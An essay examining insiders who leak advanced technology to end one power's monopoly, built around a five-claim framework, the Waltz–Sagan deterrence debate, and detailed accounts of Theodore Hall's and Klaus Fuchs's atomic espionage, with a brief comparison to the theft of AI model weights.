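# Insiders who leak advanced technology to prevent one power's monopoly

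## The argument for leaking to prevent a monopoly

Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed secrets of that work to the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, he admitted in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. His act is one of a small number of balance-motivated leaks, in which an insider, someone whose job gives authorised access to a secret technology, gives it to someone else without permission to stop one state or company from being its only owner. Besides the atomic spies of the 1940s, the usual candidates are A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who took designs for uranium plants from the Netherlands and later sold such equipment abroad, and the people who have passed on the files of AI models since 2022. It is disputed whether most of them were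 really motivated by balance.

The definition excludes several similar cases. A spy who works for money will sell to whoever pays. A whistleblower tells the public or a regulator about wrongdoing in the hope that somebody will restrain the owner, but the technology stays with the owner. A company that publishes its own AI model has the right to do so, even if the decision is unwise. A hacker who breaks in from outside never had the owner's trust.

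It is hard to tell whether an insider acted from loyalty to the recipient or a wish for balance, because leaking the same document can serve both. One test is to imagine the positions reversed: an insider who wanted balance should have been just as willing to help the United States against a Soviet monopoly, while one loyal to Moscow would have kept quiet. Few people ever face that choice, so historians have to infer motives from letters, confessions and when the insider stopped leaking.

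It also matters who receives the technology. A leak to one rival state may produce two powers that watch each other. A leak to several states creates a contest among more powers, and a leak to everyone gives the technology to people whom threats of retaliation cannot deter. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short informal post on the theft of AI models, Banerjee distinguishes the thief who sells a model to another government from the one who releases it on the internet out of conviction, and thinks the diplomatic consequences make governments unlikely to release a stolen model. An insider who wants balance therefore has to choose a recipient, and a good reason to arm one rival may not justify giving the technology to everyone.

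### The leaker's argument in five claims

An insider who wants to justify a balance-motivated leak needs all of the following.

1. Monopoly is dangerous. If one state or company alone has the decisive technology, it is likely to use it, or the threat of it, to do others serious harm.
2. The leak will create parity. The material handed over will bring the recipient to roughly equal capability, and sooner than the recipient would have got there alone.
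3. Parity is safer. A world of roughly equal rivals, together with the passage from monopoly to that world, carries less danger than leaving the monopoly in place.
4. No lawful means would do. Persuasion, resignation, public protest, regulation and treaties would fail or come too late.
5. One person may decide. The insider is entitled to impose the result on everyone who will live with it, without asking them.

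The best evidence on claim 1 is what the sole owner's leaders planned, threatened and did while they had no competitor, and whether they behaved differently afterwards. Assessing claim 2 requires technical history that shows what the recipient received, whether its engineers used it, and when they would probably have succeeded without it. This last question is easy to forget, but if the recipient would have had the weapon two years later anyway, the leak added only two years of parity, and those two years alone have to justify it.

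Claim 3 is the hardest to test because no one can rerun history with a different balance of power. The historical evidence is limited to comparing crises, near-accidents and wars under monopoly with those under parity, and there are few cases. For AI, researchers can also use formal models of technology races to study when a narrow lead tempts rivals to cut corners on safety.

Testing claim 4 means finding out which channels were open, who tried them and how they fared. Claim 5 is a moral claim, so historical records alone cannot settle it, but some facts are relevant, such as how well the insider could foresee the consequences and whether colleagues with the same access and fears judged differently. Claim 5 can be false even if the other claims are true. A leak may turn out well and still have been reckless for one person to do, so judging the decision requires separating what the insider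 could have known at the time from what happened later.

### What a leak can carry

Claim 2 depends on the technology, and bombs and AI models differ in a way that matters here.

A nuclear bomb needs a design and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in which the chain reaction runs. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium into another so that together they exceed the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. A more difficult design uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain one. Making the material is the hardest part. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, so engineers must separate out the rarer uranium-235, for example with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that exploit the slight difference in weight between the two isotopes. Making plutonium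 requires a reactor and a chemical plant. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing these materials. Kenneth Waltz (1981) notes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been tested, which suggests that the simpler design was much easier to develop than its fuel was to produce.

An insider can take out drawings, measurements, reports on separation methods, and perhaps a tiny sample, but not a factory. Documents also don't contain all of the tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice, so the recipient's engineers must learn the rest themselves by trial and error.

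An AI system needs model weights, compute and know-how. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they fit in a file. Compute is the chips and electricity needed to train and run a model. Know-how covers the choice and preparation of training data, the algorithms, and the many small decisions that the file does not record. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

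According to Banerjee, someone who stole a model's weights could run the model, remove its safety training and, if it is good at AI research, use it to help develop the next one. The weights would reveal the model's architecture but little else about how to build a successor, unless the model had been trained on the developer's internal documents. The thief would also still need chips. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could compete with OpenAI in selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it would lack the hardware and scale.

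A leaked bomb design is useless until the recipient has built an industry to produce the bomb, but it stays useful for decades. Anyone with enough chips can use a leaked AI model almost at once, but the developer keeps training, and a recipient without the know-how or compute to do the same falls behind again. An insider who leaks a model to create parity would therefore have to worry about how long it would last. Banerjee adds that if open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months, the stolen file is worth little more than what anyone can download.

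### Why parity might restrain states

The case for claims 1 and 3 comes from realism, a tradition in international relations theory that is much older than either technology. Realists start from the observation that states have no government above them and must look after their own security. A state with no equal can do more or less as it likes, and others have to rely on its good will. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," and he meant the United States as much as anyone. Even if a dominant power shows restraint today, weaker states have to consider what it may do tomorrow. Waltz compared this concern with the fear of unchecked power that led America's founders to divide their own government.

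Waltz's earlier essay applies this idea to nuclear weapons. He argued that nuclear threats had more effect when only one country could make them, and suggested that President Truman's may have helped to move Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946. He also remarked that nobody had ever used nuclear weapons in a world where two or more states had them. The only use was by the United States in 1945, when no other country had them. This supports the case for leaking, though one war is weak evidence for a general rule.

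A second owner makes such a difference because of deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the threat of retaliation. With conventional weapons, a state generally has to defeat an enemy's army before it can destroy the enemy's cities, so a government that expects to win can expect to suffer little. A country with nuclear weapons can inflict terrible damage even if it is losing or has not yet begun to fight, so an attacker would have to be certain of destroying every weapon first. Waltz notes that in 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not promise to destroy the rest. On this view, even a remote chance that a few warheads will get through is enough to make any government careful.

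The weaker side therefore does not need as many weapons as the stronger. Waltz thought it made no difference that the United States had about ten thousand warheads and the Soviet Union about six thousand, and he imagined a small power managing with ten real weapons and ten dummies. This is encouraging for an insider, because the leak only has to help the recipient build a modest force that can survive an attack.

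But this reasoning depends on a particular feature of the bomb. Waltz himself says it holds where no competitor can acquire a first-strike capability, the power to disarm a rival in one blow. If a technology let its leading owner do that, or withstand retaliation, a rival with slightly less of it might be no safer than a rival with none. Anyone who applies the nuclear argument to AI has to show that AI is like the bomb in this respect.

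Waltz's work also supports leaking less than it first appears to. He concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons, whereas a leak is meant to speed up the spread. He also held that great powers always counter one another's new weapons, usually by imitation, and saw nothing surprising in the Soviet bomb. If balances restore themselves, no insider is needed to restore them. But Waltz admitted that he could not predict from his theory when a lost balance would return. The leaker must therefore argue that even if the monopoly might end on its own, it would end only after the harm was done.

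### Why spread might bring accidents and war

The best-known reply to Waltz comes from another American political scientist, Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a published debate between the two. Sagan accepts that governments have every reason to be careful with nuclear weapons, but he denies that we can predict what will happen from this, because military organisations handle the weapons. Large organisations follow routines, pursue their own budgets and learn slowly from mistakes. Sagan argues that for deterrence to be stable, these organisations must meet three requirements: the first owner must not attack while its rival is still building weapons, both sides must have forces that can survive a first strike, and no weapon can go off by accident or without authority.

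States do not build survivable forces as readily as Waltz supposed. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but did not have a secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s. Sagan attributes the delay partly to technical trouble and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, but he also blames officers who pressed for more missiles and neglected to hide the ones they had. His most vivid example is Egypt's large conventional air force, which President Nasser considered a deterrent in June 1967. Its aircraft stood wing-tip to wing-tip, its dawn patrols landed at 7.30 each morning, and the Israelis attacked at 7.45. If Sagan is right, a country that receives leaked designs can have the bomb for many years before it has what Waltz means by deterrence, and the leak will not shorten that delay.

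Sagan draws his evidence on accidents mainly from the United States, reasoning that if a professional military under firm civilian control had such trouble, others will have more. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody had considered how that might look to Moscow. On 28 October, the command responsible for North American air defence heard that a missile from Cuba was about to strike Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape.

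None of these episodes led to an explosion, and Waltz's supporters can fairly say that the system worked. Sagan answers that surviving a serious risk once, as two states did, does not make it safe. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the contest unfair, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That shows why decades of peace cannot prove Waltz's case, but it does not refute him, because one accident, depending on its size, might still do less harm than the wars that deterrence had prevented.

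A more troubling problem for the leaker is that parity introduces a kind of accident that can't happen under a monopoly. A sole owner can drop a bomb by mistake or lose control of one, but it cannot mistake a training tape for an enemy's missiles, because it has no enemy with missiles. Claim 3 has to be true despite the risk of such false alarms.

The debate continued after the Cold War. India tested five weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six tests by the end of the month. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan asked whether the weapons would bring stability or nuclear war to the region. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, found that realism and rational deterrence theory both miss important parts of the problem, and warned that several simultaneous regional rivalries are unlike the Cold War. Waltz's own theory gives that warning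 some support, because he thought two great powers could read each other more reliably than many can. His theory therefore offers less support for an insider who leaks to several states than for one who leaks to a single rival.

### Preventive war while power is shifting

The period between monopoly and parity may be the most dangerous. A power that sees its monopoly ending has a motive to start a preventive war, which is a war meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and for a while it also has the means.

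Waltz thought the temptation to strike a rival's nuclear programme was weaker than it looks. An early strike, before the rival has a bomb, only delays the programme unless the attacker is ready to strike repeatedly or occupy the country. A late strike runs the risk that the rival already has a weapon or two. When he wrote, the one clear case was Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981, and he believed it had made Arab governments more determined to build nuclear weapons.

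Sagan examined the record of what American officers advised. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for readiness to strike first if an enemy was arming for an attack. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 and that September dismissed the head of the Air War College for advocating it to the press. Yet in August 1953, four years after the first Soviet test, General Nathan Twining was still urging his colleagues to consider general war before Soviet forces grew large enough to destroy the United States. Eisenhower rejected such proposals, largely because he could not see what anyone would do with a ruined Soviet Union after winning. American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear sites, and in 1969 the Soviet military prepared to do so, but civilian leaders held back each time.

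The record can be read for or against Waltz. No state has fought a nuclear preventive war, which he would expect, but the idea had serious advocates well after the rival was armed, which he would not. For claim 3, this means an insider who compares the monopoly with the parity that is supposed to replace it must also consider whether the leak would get the recipient safely through the period in between.

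If the owner does not discover the leak, it may reduce the danger by shortening the time during which the recipient is vulnerable to attack. If the owner finds out early, it learns that its lead is shrinking and that any attack would have to come soon. Once the weapon is built, however, it can deter an attack only if others know it exists. The insider therefore needs the transfer to stay secret while the recipient is building the weapon and the weapon to become known once it is finished, but has little control over either.

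## Theodore Hall's offer to the Soviet Union in 1944

Hall grew up in New York, the son of a furrier whose business collapsed in the Depression. He entered Harvard at 16, and in January 1944, aged 18, he arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. There he helped measure the critical mass of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He then worked on implosion, the more difficult plutonium design used in the Nagasaki bomb. In October he went home on leave for his nineteenth birthday and looked for a Soviet official to talk to.

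The best record of what Hall said is a 1944 report by a Soviet contact, who apparently wrote it on the day they met. The Russian journalist Alexander Vassiliev copied extracts from KGB files by hand in the 1990s, and the report appears in the English translation of one of his notebooks (Vassiliev, 2007). Hall's exact words are lost because the conversation was translated into Russian and back into English. But the report is the only account of his reasons that dates from before the Cold War.

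### The conversation with Kurnakov

Hall first approached Artkino, a New York distributor of Soviet films. Its director refused to discuss military matters and sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, who covered the war for a Russian-language newspaper and also worked for Soviet intelligence. Kurnakov telephoned on Sunday 22 October, and Hall visited him the next afternoon.

Hall and Kurnakov talked for almost an hour about Soviet schools and the Communist Party's changes of line. Hall had belonged to the Young Communist League and had organised for the steelworkers' union while at Harvard, but he had cooled towards the League because he found its leaders narrow-minded. He worried that once communism had made everyone comfortable, people would have nothing left to strive for. Kurnakov could not tell what Hall's politics now were. When Hall began biting his nails, Kurnakov showed him a newspaper cutting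 about American flying bombs and asked whether that was the trouble, and Hall said it was much worse.

Hall then described the atomic bomb. Kurnakov interrupted to ask why he thought he should reveal American secrets for the Soviet Union's sake. Hall replied that it was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He said that because nobody could make the other countries give up the bomb, the Soviet Union should know that it existed and keep up with the experiments and construction. That way, it would not arrive at a peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail". He added that the British were fully involved, and that the United States was ahead because it had spent billions of dollars and gathered the best physicists in Europe.

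Hall had brought a written report, which he said any physicist would understand. Kurnakov wondered whether it was a trap but took the report anyway. His wife carried the papers out of the house while he wandered the streets to lead away anyone who might be watching.

Kurnakov was not a physicist. According to him, Hall said a two-ton atomic bomb would be as powerful as 20 to 50 ordinary bombs of the same weight. The Nagasaki bomb was hundreds of times more powerful than that. If Kurnakov garbled the estimate or failed to question it, he may also have garbled some of Hall's reasons.

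### Loyalty and balance in the 1944 reasons

The remark about trust expresses loyalty to a side. Someone who believes that only Moscow can be trusted with a weapon has no reason to help Washington against a Soviet monopoly, so on this ground Hall fails the test of imagining the positions reversed. His next words suggest the same loyalty. If the Soviet Union had to know about the bomb because nobody could take it away from the others, then sharing it was second best, and Hall would apparently have preferred that only the Soviet Union have it.

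The remark about blackmail is a limited argument for balance. Hall feared that the Western allies would use the bomb to dictate the peace. Kurnakov did not report Hall expressing any fear that they would drop it on Soviet cities, or saying that the Soviet Union should build its own. But knowing about a weapon gives little protection against an owner who threatens to use it. Either Hall had not thought this through or he assumed that Soviet physicists would put his information to use. His offer to report on later experiments makes the second more likely. Even while making this argument, he called the Soviet Union the country on which his generation's fate depended.

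Hall sympathized with the Soviet Union before he knew about the bomb. The journalist Dave Lindorff, who published a biography of Hall in 2023, writes in The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* that Hall and his roommate, Saville Sax, had already discussed the Soviet Union's exclusion from some new weapon while at Harvard. Both disliked the exclusion, but neither yet knew what the weapon was, so their concern at that point cannot have been a nuclear monopoly.

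Sax's part in the decision is hard to measure. He was a member of the Young Communist League, and his mother, a Communist, worked for a charity that sent aid to Russia. In November 1944 the Soviet intelligence station in New York told Moscow that handing over the report had been Sax's idea. Hall later spoke as if the decision had been his alone. In Scheer's interview *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), Lindorff said that the two friends had discussed which country to choose, and that Sax had ruled out France and Britain because neither would stop the United States from using the bomb and only the Russians could. This is purely an argument about the balance of power, and if Lindorff's account is right, the friends chose Moscow for its power as well as its politics. But Sax died in 1980, and Kurnakov reported no such discussion.

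The 1944 record may make Hall sound more devoted to the Soviet Union than he was. He was trying to win over Kurnakov, a stranger known for pro-Soviet journalism, so he had reason to stress his sympathies. Kurnakov also had reason to present Hall to his superiors as a friend.

### What Hall said in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, the American government published decoded Soviet cables that named Hall. He then told the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, in written statements for their book *Bombshell* (1997), that during 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. According to The Independent's *Obituary*, he reasoned that another depression might bring a fascist government to power in the United States, which might use the bomb to dominate the world. In a 1998 interview for CNN's series on the Cold War, he said that a monopoly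 "could turn one nation into a menace", as Germany had become under the Nazis, and that it had been right to break it.

In 1944 Hall worried about the Soviet Union's position at a peace conference and thought it needed to know about the bomb. By the 1990s he was describing a danger to the whole world from what the United States might become, and he said the purpose had been to end the monopoly so that a second nuclear power could deter the first. He also no longer said that Moscow deserved trust. In 1997 he conceded that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state, though he still thought the "brash youth" of 1944 had been right in essence.

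In *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) is suspicious of Hall's claim that he acted for the sake of a balance of power. He points out that this motive was easier to claim in 1997 than in 1944, and he suspects that ego had a good deal to do with the decision of a brilliant 19-year-old who thought he knew better than everyone else. The Independent also urged caution, because the details of how and why Hall became a spy come largely from Hall himself.

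The suspicion is fair, but the evidence suggests that Hall did not invent the balance motive in old age. He had talked about blackmail in 1944. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* also quotes a 2003 memoir by his widow, Joan, who remembered asking him for his reasons in 1947, the year they married. He told her that he had feared the United States might become "a very reactionary power" and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to everyone else. She was not a neutral witness, and she was writing more than fifty years later. If she remembered correctly, though, he was making the argument about American politics within three years of the leak.

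A memorandum that Hall wrote in 1997 helps to explain how he could hold both motives. He recalled believing that socialism had achieved great things in production, education and health care. He had divided wartime politics into good guys, from Roosevelt's supporters to the Communists, and bad guys, the fascists. In this view, Americans like him were already on the same side as the Soviet Union, so helping it did not mean changing sides. The danger he saw was that fascists might take over the United States and gain control of the bomb.

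In 1944 Hall seems to have wanted a balance of power on behalf of a political camp, and he would probably not have armed the United States against a Soviet monopoly. By 1998 he seems to have given up that political allegiance but still favored a balance. In a radio interview he even said that he had had no interest in assisting the Soviet Union and had wanted only to help the world, a claim that Kurnakov's report contradicts.

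### The claim that he intended only a brief contact

Hall also wrote in 1997 that he had contemplated only "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" to let Moscow know that the project existed. He had expected very limited contact, "but it was not to be".

The evidence in the Soviet files counts against Hall. At that first meeting he offered to arrange more meetings so that he could report on the experiments. He told Kurnakov that everyone knew the principle of the bomb, so progress in the practical work on the explosion and the design mattered more. When Kurnakov did not introduce him to a Soviet official within a few days, Hall sent Sax to the consulate with another copy of the report. In March 1945 it was Hall who wrote to Sax that they needed to meet. Sax took a bus to Albuquerque, a city near Los Alamos, and told an official who questioned him on arrival that he had come to look at the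 university. He copied Hall's notes in milk onto a newspaper, burned the notes and carried the newspaper back to New York, where a Soviet officer complained about how much work it took to develop the writing.

Hall later met a more experienced courier, Lona Cohen, in Albuquerque, shortly after the bombing of Japan. According to the Guardian obituary that Spartacus Educational reprints, he kept up his Soviet contacts until late 1949. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he passed on information about the hydrogen bomb after moving to the University of Chicago.

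Hall may have told himself at the start that his contact with the Soviets would soon be over. But he had another reason to write in 1997 that he had "contemplated" an encounter, since the word committed him to very little. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* noted that his statements did not admit to any specific act of espionage, and the Guardian reported that he had at first refused to confirm his role for fear of prosecution.

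### Groves's remark about the Russians

Accounts sympathetic to Hall often give a further reason for his offer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, is supposed to have told a group of scientists over dinner that the bomb's real target was the Soviet Union. If Hall knew of this, he had good evidence, from the head of the project, for the first of the leaker's claims, that the monopoly was dangerous.

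Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team who left the project late in 1944, heard Groves make the remark and published the story in 1985. He placed it in March 1944, during a relaxed conversation at the house where he was lodging, and did not claim to remember the exact words. Lindorff tells Scheer a more dramatic version, in which the British scientists were giving a dinner for Groves. Over dessert they discussed whether they should still build the bomb now that Germany would not get one, and Groves stood up and declared that its purpose was to control the Russians. The story then spread through the whole laboratory, where Oppenheimer, its director, let scientists talk freely among themselves.

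It is much less certain that Hall heard Groves's remark. The anthropologist Gusterson (2023) writes that reports of it prompted Hall to act, but he cites no statement by Hall. Kurnakov does not mention Groves in his report. If Hall had heard that the general in charge saw the Soviet Union as the target, he would probably have told Kurnakov, and it would have been strange for an intelligence agent to leave that out. Hall also gave different reasons when he published his own account in 1997.

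Hall and others at Los Alamos knew that the project was keeping its work from the Russians. David Greenglass, a machinist there who also spied for Moscow, told his Soviet contacts in December 1944 that the camp's leaders were quite open about this and that left-leaning staff resented it. One of them was Roy Glauber, a young physicist who shared a room with Hall and had access to the laboratory's secrets. Early in 1945 Glauber said that he would inform the Soviet Union himself if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already taken steps to do so, Glauber took fright, withdrew what he had said and moved out two weeks later.

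### Why Moscow wanted a second source

Hall's first report covered the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the bomb. He later supplied details of the implosion design and of methods for purifying plutonium, a list of the project's sites, and a short account of four ways to separate uranium-235. The New York station told Moscow that the notes Sax brought back from Albuquerque were "on the whole very valuable".

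Moscow already had, or would soon have, much of this from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. It is unclear whether Hall or Fuchs first told Moscow about implosion. Albright and Kunstel believe that Hall gave Sax a page on it in New Mexico in late 1944. But the trip by Sax that Vassiliev found in the files took place in spring 1945, after Fuchs had handed over working notes in February.

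Moscow cared less about whether Hall or Fuchs reported first than about whether their reports agreed. Soviet intelligence officers worried constantly about false information, and at first they suspected that Hall and Sax were working for the FBI. Because any single source might be a plant or mistaken, they routinely compared sources. When an anonymous American sent in a secret document in the summer of 1944, headquarters took it seriously partly because other sources confirmed its contents. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so neither could have adjusted his story to match the other's. If both described the same arrangement of explosives around the same plutonium core, Soviet physicists could be fairly sure that Los Alamos was building it.

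The agreement between the two men's reports did not guarantee that the design would work, because both were reporting the beliefs of one laboratory and would have passed on its physicists' mistakes. Wellerstein says the Soviets never entirely trusted the stolen material and redid the work themselves. Estimates of how much time the spies saved them vary, but the matching reports at least showed Soviet scientists which approach was worth repeating.

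### Why prosecutors never charged him

By early 1950, American codebreakers in a secret project later known as Venona had decoded a Soviet telegram from November 1944 that named Hall, gave his age and said that he had handed over a report on Los Alamos. The FBI questioned Hall and Sax separately in March 1951, and both denied everything. Hall later recalled putting on his coat and walking to the lift, expecting handcuffs at every step. The Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) reports that Robert McQueen, the agent who had questioned Hall, said in 1996 that he was convinced of Hall's guilt but "could never develop enough evidence to prosecute him".

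The evidence against Hall was the telegram, which the government would not produce in court because doing so would have revealed that its codebreakers were reading Soviet traffic. This secrecy achieved little, since Moscow had already learned of the codebreaking from its own spies. Without the telegram, prosecutors needed a confession or a witness. Harry Gold, the courier who confessed and told the FBI about Fuchs and Greenglass, had never worked with Hall. Lona Cohen had fled to the Soviet Union. Glauber might have talked, but the FBI did not question him until 1966, when he denied knowing anything.

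Lindorff is not convinced by this explanation. He obtained the FBI's file on Hall's elder brother, Edward, an Air Force officer who designed rocket engines for nuclear missiles and later developed the Minuteman missile. In January 1951 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, warned General Joseph Carroll, the head of Air Force investigations, about the family connection. In March Hoover asked permission to interview Edward, but his agents had to wait until June. The Air Force promoted Edward within weeks, and early the next year the FBI effectively dropped its case against Theodore. Lindorff infers that the Air Force was protecting Edward because it needed him. The historian Peter Kuznick, whom Lindorff quotes in The Nation, adds that the FBI had used leads from the same telegrams to prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg without revealing the source.

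The dates fit, but Lindorff has no letter in which Carroll tells Hoover to stop, and the Air Force told him that it had no file on Edward. The Rosenberg case is also not a close parallel, because accomplices testified against the Rosenbergs and nobody was available to testify against Hall. The lack of evidence would probably have been enough to protect him from prosecution, though the Air Force may have made the FBI more willing to give up.

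Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and spent the rest of his career in biological research. Russian intelligence continued to protect him. According to *Project SOLO and Seborers*, an article in a CIA journal, memoirs by KGB officers in the early 1990s described an invented Los Alamos spy, "Perseus", whose traits did not fit Hall. By the time the cables came out, so many witnesses had died that a trial would have been very difficult. Hall died in November 1999.

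### Lindorff's and Gusterson's verdicts

Lindorff thinks Hall may have prevented a war. He argues that American planners in the late 1940s wanted about 400 bombs to destroy the Soviet Union as an industrial society, and that the United States was building them when nobody threatened it. In his view, the Soviet test of August 1949 came before the stockpile was ready and thwarted the plan. Hall was more cautious. He told Albright and Kunstel that the United States might have dropped the bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and that "if I helped to prevent that, I accept the charge".

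Lindorff's argument is weakest where he infers intentions from war plans. Military staffs draw up plans for wars that their governments never mean to start, and a large stockpile could also have served to deter the Soviet army in Europe. However, Truman publicly rejected preventive war only after the Soviet test, and nobody knows what a president with 400 bombs and no nuclear rival would have done in a crisis. Hall may have prevented a war, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Lindorff also admits that Hall wrongly expected the standoff to lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, when it led to an arms race.

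Gusterson finds it ironic that Oppenheimer, the patriot, hoped to put the bomb under international control, while Hall, the young communist, reasoned like a realist and settled for two hostile powers deterring each other. In the 1990s, Gusterson interviewed an old Soviet weapons designer in Moscow, who said that after the Soviet test in 1949 he could finally sleep because his country was safe from the Americans. Gusterson supposes Hall would have been pleased to hear this, but adds that living in Hall's world rather than Oppenheimer's "is nothing to celebrate".

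The label "realist" fits Hall better in 1998 than in 1944, when he told Kurnakov that the Soviet Union could be trusted with the bomb. A realist like Waltz would not have said that of any country. Gusterson and Lindorff disagree less about Hall than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Lindorff compares the nuclear standoff with a war that the United States might have started while it alone had the bomb. Gusterson compares it with a world in which international control had succeeded. His comparison counts against Hall only if such control was achievable in 1944, and Kurnakov recorded no sign that Hall had considered whether it was.

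## Klaus Fuchs and the other atomic spies: loyalty or balance

Fuchs gave Moscow more than Hall did, and he explained himself in detail within a year of ending his spying. He said almost nothing about wanting to prevent an American monopoly, a motive one would expect him to mention if many of the atomic spies had held it. Of the others, only Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked in Canada, said soon after his spying that he had not wanted atomic energy to belong to the United States alone.

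Fuchs grew up in Germany, the son of a Lutheran pastor who taught his children to follow their consciences even against authority. According to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* (1987), he sided with the Social Democrats at university, then joined the Communist Party because the Social Democrats were resisting the Nazis so feebly. Nazi thugs once beat him and threw him into a river. After Hitler took power, the party told him to finish his studies because a communist Germany would need technically trained people, and he reached England in 1933. The British government interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, shipped him to Canada and released him in January 1941. That summer Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, hired him to help with the theory of a British atomic bomb.

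According to Vassiliev's notes, Soviet military intelligence recruited Fuchs in August 1941 on the recommendation of a German communist official. Fuchs said he made the decision himself and found a contact through another party member. Both accounts can be true if he went to the party first. He later worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235, and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. After the war he ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

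### The statement of 27 January 1950

Decoded Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, but MI5, the British security service, could not use them in court. Months of phone taps and surveillance produced nothing, and The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, a catalogue entry for his MI5 file, attributes his conviction solely to his confession. He dictated the confession to William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, at the War Office, then made alterations and initialled every page. He seems to have believed he could return to his job at Harwell afterwards. If so, he had a reason to present himself as honest and reformed, and his account of his doubts may be a little too neat.

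Fuchs had learned from his father to trust his own conscience, but in politics he had mostly trusted the party. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes him as saying that the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939 gave him his first doubts about Soviet foreign policy. He settled them by accepting that Moscow had signed the pact to gain time. He also defended the Soviet attack on Finland that year in an argument with Max Born, his professor in Edinburgh. He told Skardon that when he began passing secrets, he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and therefore did not hesitate to give all the information he had.

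Fuchs said he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments. In one he made friends, helped people and was the kind of man he wanted to be. The other contained the spying, and he relied on it to keep him from giving himself away. Looking back, he called this "a controlled schizophrenia", though at the time he had thought it made him a free man, independent of the society around him.

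This arrangement also kept his reasons from anyone who might have challenged them. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was friendly with Fuchs but knew nothing of his real opinions. Bethe recalled that when the scientists there talked about exchanging information internationally, Fuchs neither pressed for it nor held back. The leaker's last claim is that one person may decide for everybody, and Fuchs had made sure he would hear no objection from the colleagues best able to judge what he was giving away.

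After the war, Fuchs again began to doubt Soviet policy and came to disapprove of many things the Soviet government did. He still believed it would build a new world, and that he would one day take part in it and tell its leaders what they were doing wrong. In the closing pages of his statement, which appear in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at Harwell he had become more selective about what he handed over. He last gave the Russians information in February or March 1949. He missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next.

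Fuchs thought the worst thing he had done was to reveal the principle of the plutonium bomb. He also said that at first he had meant only to let the Russians know that work on a bomb was under way, and had supplied details because they asked for them. He may well have started that modestly, but he was soon an energetic source. In March 1944 he gave his New York courier 50 pages at a single meeting and promised production drawings. By April he was asking what else Moscow needed and what it thought of his work.

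Fuchs came closest to an argument for balance in his suspicion of Western aims. He believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. That is a reason to distrust Britain and the United States with a new weapon, so it gives some support to the claim that a monopoly would be dangerous. But Fuchs was complaining about the conduct of the war, and the obvious remedy was to help the Soviet Union win. He said nothing about what the United States might do with a monopoly or about two powers restraining each other.

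Other remarks suggest that Fuchs wanted a Soviet victory rather than a balance of power. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, prints the part of his confession that prosecutors read out in court. In it, Fuchs said it had become evident that the time when Russia would spread its influence all over Europe was far away, and that he therefore had to decide whether he could go on without being sure he was doing right. In prison he told Peierls that he had planned to correct the Soviet leaders once he had "helped the Russians take over everything".

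If Fuchs wanted to prevent an American monopoly, it is hard to see why he would have left that out. It would have sounded better to a British officer than faith in Stalin's foreign policy, particularly when Britain had no bomb of its own. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, points out that American reluctance to share nuclear knowledge was already straining relations.

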